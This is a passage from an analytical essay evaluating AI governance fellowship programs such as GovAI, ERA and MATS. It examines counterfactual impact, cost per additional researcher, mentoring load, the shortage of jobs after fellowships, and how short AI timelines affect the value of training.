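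The survey is more useful for learning what alumni thought had helped them. They mentioned greater skill most often (32 times), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three all help people get hired, and together they drew more than twice as many mentions as skill. If governance fellows are similar, a program can help someone's career considerably without making them a much better researcher.

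ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 people, out of more than 200 fellows, who work on risks from advanced AI. The list is a selection of successes, so readers can't calculate a retention rate from it. One of the 27, Claire Dennis, studied the United Nations' role in AI governance at ERA in 2023, then became a research scholar at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA and GovAI can both reasonably count her as a success, but a funder who combined their lists would count her twice.

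### How many would have entered anyway

Suppose 80 of every 100 alumni work in AI governance. If 80 would have entered the field without the fellowship, the program had no effect on how many entered. If only 50 would have, it added 30 people, an effect of 30 percentage points. The retention rate is 80% in both cases, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth.

The 0.8 from the 2022 survey can't be used as the missing figure to show that the fellowships had no effect. It was the average of fellows' own forecasts of how likely they were to spend at least five years working on any existential risk, while Clay's 80% was the share of a different group who seemed to be working in AI safety when he looked. Fellows also made their first forecasts after they had been accepted, so those forecasts already included any benefit they expected from the program. Nobody asked them how likely such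 a career would be without it.

In the 2022 survey, fellows reported what they would have done that summer if they had been rejected. The most common answers were an internship unrelated to existential risk, independent research or study, nothing related to their career, and another job in the effective altruism movement. So most would have missed a summer of mentored research on these risks, though they might still have entered the field a year later by another route.

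In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from MATS's earlier survey. She noted that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and argued that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. Their willingness to work unpaid shows that they wanted what MATS offered, but they may still have needed the program to find a mentor or a job.

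A program that adds nobody to the field could still be valuable if it gets people there sooner. Ryan Kidd of MATS told Thomas-Walters in a reply that getting people there sooner was the program's main aim. He cited a survey in which 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. These figures are again alumni's own guesses.

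Counting fellows' new jobs may also overstate the gain to the field. If an employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the program changed who does the work but not how much gets done. Finding out would mean asking employers who their next choice was.

### Comparing fellows with people who missed out

Aird suggested tracing former fellows' careers and comparing them with, for example, those of people who seemed similar but hadn't done a program. He expected it to be hard to show what had caused any difference, but thought the research would still add to what was known. The main problem is finding people who are similar enough. Fellows may be more able or determined than others with the same degrees, and those qualities would help their careers with or without a program.

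Thomas-Walters suggested using rejected applicants instead. Most programs score applications and turn many people away. An evaluator could compare the share of applicants just above and just below the cutoff who worked full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. The two groups should be nearly alike except that one got in, so a jump in that share at the cutoff would estimate the program's effect. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

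The method works only if small differences in scores mean little, which seems likely here. Thomas-Walters cited a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again later. The two who turned out best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

One cohort would be too small for the method, so programs would have to pool their data. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants. An organizer from ML4Good, which runs AI safety training programs, objected that a program's value comes mostly from its few best participants, who are never near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Either could be right, so comparing applicants near the cutoff would be more useful for deciding whether a program should take ten more people than for deciding whether it should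 exist.

Rejected applicants can also go to another program. If someone whom GovAI turns down spends the summer at ERA, the comparison measures how much better GovAI is than ERA, and it could find almost no effect even if both programs help people a lot.

Thomas-Walters checked what 17 AI safety training programs, including ERA and MATS but not GovAI, had published about their results. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. GovAI's alumni figures have no comparison group either. The nearest examples of such comparisons Thomas-Walters found were studies of early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator, and Fodor and Tidmarsh's 2024 survey of effective altruism conference attendees. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had investigated MATS's impact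 in detail several times but hadn't published the results.

Another commenter proposed that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round, which would give stronger evidence. Economists have similarly used randomized waiting lists to evaluate schools and job training. Kidd objected that MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that results would take 6 to 18 months to appear. These objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants. GovAI would be a good place to start such a study, since it received about 18,000 fellowship applications in 2025 and has built a database of its alumni's careers. It would still have to find out what happened to the people it nearly accepted.

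## Costs, quality and the shortage of jobs afterwards

Even a program that brings people into AI governance may be a poor use of money or of senior researchers' time. Hadshar and Lorch estimated how many hours people spent on FHI's 2020 fellowship. They hadn't tracked their time, so the figures are guesses.

### What a fellowship costs

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Organizing | about 280 |
| Administration | 110–130 |
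| Reviewing applications | 40–60 |
| Introductions to researchers | about 100 |
| Advice on the organizers' plans | 4–20 |
| Mentoring | about 170 |
| Total | 704–760 |

The total comes to 26 to 28 hours for each of the 27 fellows. Senior researchers supplied less than half of that, spending about ten hours per fellow on mentoring and introductions, or 12 to 13 if everyone who reviewed applications and advised the organizers was also a senior researcher. A manager who spends two hours a week with one junior employee spends about as much time in six weeks. This supports Aird's view that programs need little of senior people's time.

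One mentor got some help in return, because the fellow took on a project the mentor would otherwise have wanted to do. An hour of the fellow's work was worth only slightly less than an hour of the mentor's. Hadshar and Lorch reported no other case of this kind.

Choosing the fellows took about as long as mentoring them. The organizers spent roughly three of their seven weeks on selection, and colleagues spent another 40 to 60 hours reading applications. About 650 people applied for CERI's 24 places in 2022, and the application's essay section took about two hours. Applicants therefore spent more than 50 hours per place, about twice as long as FHI's organizers, mentors and staff together spent on each fellow.

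Organizing may take less time per fellow as programs grow. The Centre for Effective Altruism's organizers spent about 200 hours on 11 fellows in 2019, or 18 hours per fellow, compared with about ten hours at FHI a year later.

FHI spent money only on stipends, because the program was remote and the mentors were volunteers. In 2022, CHERI paid its fellows about $6,000 for eight weeks. CERI paid about $7,060 and SERI about $7,500, both for ten weeks. All three also covered travel and accommodation for at least some in-person stays.

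Stipends are only part of the cost of a residential program. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $509,543 for CERI's 2022 program, or about $21,000 for each of its 24 fellows, three times the stipend. The next year, the program was renamed ERA and its grant was £661,720 (about $823,000), according to Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship*. ERA had 31 fellows that summer, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023), so the grant was about $26,500 per fellow for eight weeks. These grants only approximate the programs' costs, because a program may have other funders or money left over, and Open Philanthropy later revised the amount it published for 2023.

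Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* describes a more recent grant to ERA of about $2.3 million for two fellowship programs and a conference. IIIT-H, a technology institute in India, described a recent ERA cohort of 30. If both programs were that size, the grant comes to about $39,000 per fellow, including the cost of the conference.

GovAI now pays higher stipends than the 2022 programs did. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* lists a stipend of $21,000 for three months in Washington in early 2027. That is about as much as CERI's entire grant per fellow in 2022. The London stipend was £12,000, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. Higher stipends may be needed to attract people who would have to leave well-paid jobs.

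### The cost of each additional researcher

A funder who wants more people in AI governance needs to know the cost of each person who wouldn't otherwise have entered the field:

cost per additional researcher = cost per fellow ÷ share of fellows whose entry the program caused

Suppose a program spends $25,000 on each of 100 fellows, or $2.5 million in total. If 30 of them enter the field because of the program, each additional researcher costs about $83,000. If only ten do, each costs $250,000. Dividing the $25,000 by a retention rate of 80% would give about $31,000, which is far too low because it counts people who would have entered the field anyway.

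The same calculation applies to senior researchers' time. At 12 hours per fellow, each additional researcher takes 40 hours if the program caused 30% of fellows to enter the field, and 120 hours if it caused 10%. Most of the uncertainty about cost-effectiveness comes from the share of fellows who entered because of the program, since that is unknown while the cost per fellow is roughly known.

The calculation is different for a program that mainly gets people into the field sooner. If fellows entered an average of six months earlier, a cost of $25,000 per fellow would come to $50,000 per extra year of work. Neither calculation includes the benefit to people who learn that research doesn't suit them, or accounts for some researchers being much more valuable than others.

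### Whether growth lowers quality

A larger program might have to accept weaker applicants, but there is little sign of this at the best-known programs. When applications rose from about 90 for the 2019 fellowship to about 300 for FHI's in 2020, Hadshar and Lorch thought the number of strong applicants had risen in proportion. GovAI received 9,700 applications in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. It increased the number of fellows from 36 to 81 but still accepted only about 0.4% of applications.

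Selection at that scale is also unreliable. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek noted that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and that reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each. Programs therefore probably reject many people who would do as well as those they accept. Zurek suggested telling applicants when they had narrowly missed a place, and letting them go straight to interviews at similar programs. This would take few resources and save some of the time applicants and reviewers now spend repeating the early stages of selection.

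Mentoring is more likely to suffer. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025, much more slowly than the number of fellows. Some supervisors come from GovAI's wider network, so fellows didn't necessarily get less attention. But GovAI must have relied more on outside supervisors, asked more of its own researchers, or both.

Some of the support fellows need doesn't have to come from a senior researcher. When FHI asked how another mentor might have supported them better, four fellows mentioned more accountability, management or structure. ERA gives each fellow a research manager as well as a mentor. In 2023 it had seven research managers, about one for every four or five fellows. They helped fellows refine their projects and find mentors before the program began. A research manager can keep a project on schedule, but is less able than a senior researcher to judge whether its conclusions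 are right or to recommend the fellow to a specialist employer.

It is harder to tell whether the research has become better or worse. Hadshar and Lorch listed fellows' papers without rating them and didn't consider papers the program's main benefit. ERA's founder, Nandini Shiralkar, likewise told Trinity College Cambridge that publication wasn't the main aim. If they are right, mediocre papers matter less than poor mentoring, although employers who read a weak paper may reasonably hold it against the fellow.

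### Mental health

Of the 27 fellows in FHI's 2020 program, 15 reported some difficulty with their mental health during it, and Hadshar and Lorch considered three of these cases significant. Four of the 15 said the fellowship had contributed. Two of them blamed open-ended work with no clear path to success, one felt like an impostor, and one had trouble with time zones. Thirteen fellows, including three of these four, said the program had supported them, mostly through individual conversations.

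The program took place online in the first summer of the pandemic, so many fellows might have had difficulties whatever they were doing. The total of 15 is weak evidence about fellowships in general. The reasons the four fellows gave are more useful. An in-person program avoids time-zone problems, but research is still open-ended, and a highly selective program may make people more likely to feel like impostors.

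Hadshar and Lorch told fellows at the start of the program that several outcomes would count as success, and later thought they should have said this before it began. They didn't recommend setting everyone a single clear goal, because they thought some fellows would find that difficult.

### The gap in 2023

In May 2023, Stein-Perlman complained that the path into AI governance had become particularly weak. Rethink Priorities, SERI and AI Impacts (which researches the future of AI) had no summer research programs that year, and there were as few job openings as ever. He attributed this partly to money and mentoring, but he mostly blamed organizations for not prioritizing early-career people, and the community for not making anyone responsible for noticing the problem.

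Gabriel Mukobi, one of SERI's organizers, gave an example that fits this explanation. People at SERI and MATS had discussed a governance program modeled on MATS. They hadn't started it because they had other priorities, not because they had decided against it.

Peter Wildeford said that Rethink Priorities had lacked staff capacity and money, especially after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major funder of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities had instead put much of its operations capacity into helping ERA run a large fellowship. GovAI and CHERI also had programs that summer, so beginners still had some options, though there were fewer places than there might have been.

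Wildeford preferred to create permanent jobs, because he thought a lack of options after a fellowship was the tighter limit. He saw the same problem for people leaving MATS. His preference is consistent with Aird's 2021 ranking, which put research organizations above training programs.

Aird replied that there was room to expand and improve the path into AI strategy, governance and policy. He already spent a fair amount of time on this through grantmaking, giving career advice and advising people who ran training projects. He also advertised a research job on the AI governance team he co-led at Rethink Priorities, and hoped to open more around September. He didn't say whether he agreed with Wildeford about which was scarcer, but his team was creating the kind of job Wildeford wanted.

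### Growth since then

Programs have since grown quickly. GovAI's director reported a record 74 full-time fellows in 2025, and its talent team counted 81, possibly including part-time fellows. GovAI planned for around 100 in 2026, in London and Washington. IAPS lists 28 fellows for 2026, ten of them senior. At least five had already been fellows or research fellows at other AI programs, so at most 23 were new to the field.

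kierangreig (2023) wrote in *Rethink Priorities’ 2023 Summary, 2024 Strategy, and Funding Gaps* that IAPS had "evolved out of" Aird's former team. Aird now directs AI grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, one of GovAI's funders, and Longview describes him as a co-founder and advisor of IAPS. So people who had argued for training programs in 2021 later helped create both jobs and fellowships.

It is less clear whether the number of jobs has kept up. In 2025, GovAI hosted 45 more fellows than the year before and added six people to its research team. It also had 15 research scholars in one-year visiting posts, which some people use as a step between a fellowship and a permanent job. It gave three former scholars longer-term positions. GovAI expected its larger operations team to let it add up to 30 staff over the coming years, far fewer than the number of fellows it expects to train in that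 time.

Most fellows will therefore have to find work elsewhere, and they have more places to look than in 2021. GovAI's 2025 fellows went to the UK's AI Security Institute, several think tanks, and companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Aird focused mostly on jobs at organizations connected to effective altruism. If governments and companies keep hiring, the number of research jobs at effective altruism organizations will limit training programs less than Wildeford expected.

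GovAI found that about 60% of alumni have a longer-term governance job after a year. It published this figure in early 2026, before anyone from the 2025 cohorts had been out of the program for a year. The figure therefore describes people who finished when the program was less than half as large, and doesn't show whether larger cohorts find jobs at the same rate. Placing the same share of 100 fellows each year would require about 60 suitable openings for GovAI fellows alone.

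A shortage of jobs also wastes training. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes skilled people who apply repeatedly, become discouraged and find work in another field because they need an income. It attributes this to poor matching of people to jobs, but a field that trains more people than employers can pay can also lose people this way, even when matching works well.

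### Programs for people who aren't researchers

Christopher Clay objected in 2025 that the field was training too many researchers and too few people for other roles. In about 30 hours of research, he found more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety and governance, only three of them for people who didn't want to do research. None of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. He cited a survey in which 25 leaders in effective altruism said leadership, policy expertise and media engagement were the most valuable skills to recruit for.

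Clay thought this caused three problems. Good organizers, advocates and communicators leave the field when they fail to get into research fellowships. Others try to become researchers because that seems to be the approved path. Employers also treat a research fellowship as a sign of commitment to the field, even for jobs that involve no research, so a capable manager from a technology company may look less committed than a former fellow despite having more relevant experience.

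A commenter who had done a lot of hiring disagreed with the last point. Given only Clay's descriptions, they would choose a former researcher to manage a team, because it is easier to teach a researcher to manage people than to teach a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. A former civil servant who taught mathematics had a similar experience. These are good reasons to prefer researchers for managing technical teams, but they apply less to AI governance, where someone who knows how a ministry works may already have the knowledge that is hardest to teach.

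Another commenter pointed out that a poor research paper usually wastes only the mentor's time, while poor operations work can seriously harm an organization. Clay had heard that organizations were reluctant to take inexperienced operations staff for this reason. Training programs outside research may therefore work better for people who already have experience.

GovAI took that approach with the Applied Track it planned for its 2026 summer fellowship. The track was for people who had worked in communications, policy, advocacy, operations, fundraising or similar roles in other fields. They would spend three months on a project other than traditional research, while learning about AI governance and meeting people in the field. GovAI cited growing demand for people in these roles.

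Kairos, which runs AI safety talent programs, and the research center Constellation started the Generator Residency for the same reason. They announced it in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*. The first 27 residents spent three months in Berkeley in summer 2026, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Some organized workshops for professionals changing careers, and others worked as chiefs of staff at new or growing organizations. These programs partly answer Clay's objection, but they are too new for anyone to know where their participants will work in a year.

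### Training outside effective altruism

Aird also considered PhDs and other training from outside effective altruism, which cost the movement very little because universities and ordinary employers pay for them and supply the supervisors. The fellows in the 2022 survey thought they had gained only slightly more research skill than they would have in an academic internship. If they are right, a university can teach research about as well as a fellowship can, and the main advantage of a fellowship is contact with people in the field.

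For AI governance, a job in government or at a mainstream think tank may be better training than either. It pays a salary and teaches how officials make decisions, which employers say many candidates don't know. But it may take years and teach little about AI, and some people will lose interest or find another career they prefer.

People can also combine the two. One of IAPS's senior fellows spent a decade in the British Foreign Office and then did a winter fellowship at GovAI. Someone with that background needs a fellowship mainly to learn about AI and get introductions, which can be done in a few months.

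Part of that knowledge is available for even less. Replying to Stein-Perlman, Will Aldred, who had led discussions in an online AI governance course, estimated that the reading list provided about 90% of the course's value. He advised people to start reading without waiting for the next round. Reading doesn't provide a mentor or show whether someone can do research, but people who do it first can spend more of a fellowship on the parts that are expensive to provide.

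### Time to payoff

All of these options take time, and some forecasters think there may be little left. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's authors thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed its development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

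Applications for GovAI's next Washington fellowship closed in July 2026, and the program ends in April 2027. If a fellow takes another year to settle into a longer-term job, that brings them to April 2028. Someone who starts a PhD in 2027 will finish it several years later.

If those forecasts are right, programs should favor people who can immediately use what they learn. For example, GovAI planned an autumn 2026 round of its part-time Policy Program for congressional and executive branch staff and think tank researchers, who could apply the material in their existing jobs. An undergraduate would have far less time to become useful.

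AI may soon reduce the value of training beginners. Zurek wrote in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that recent AI progress was already shifting demand toward senior people, at least in technical research. If the same happens in AI governance, fellows would still benefit from contacts, references and knowledge of how institutions work.

There are also reasons to keep training beginners. Even those forecasts leave a substantial chance that AI won't outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If it doesn't, a field that stopped training beginners in 2027 would have fewer experienced people in the 2030s. Governments may want people to make or check important decisions even after AI can do most of the analysis. GovAI expects demand for its work to grow as AI advances.

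The hypothetical program above costs $83,000 per additional researcher, or $8,300 per year of work if the researcher works for ten years. If AI replaced that researcher after one year, that year of work would cost $83,000 in training on top of salary, and hiring someone who could already do the job would often be cheaper.
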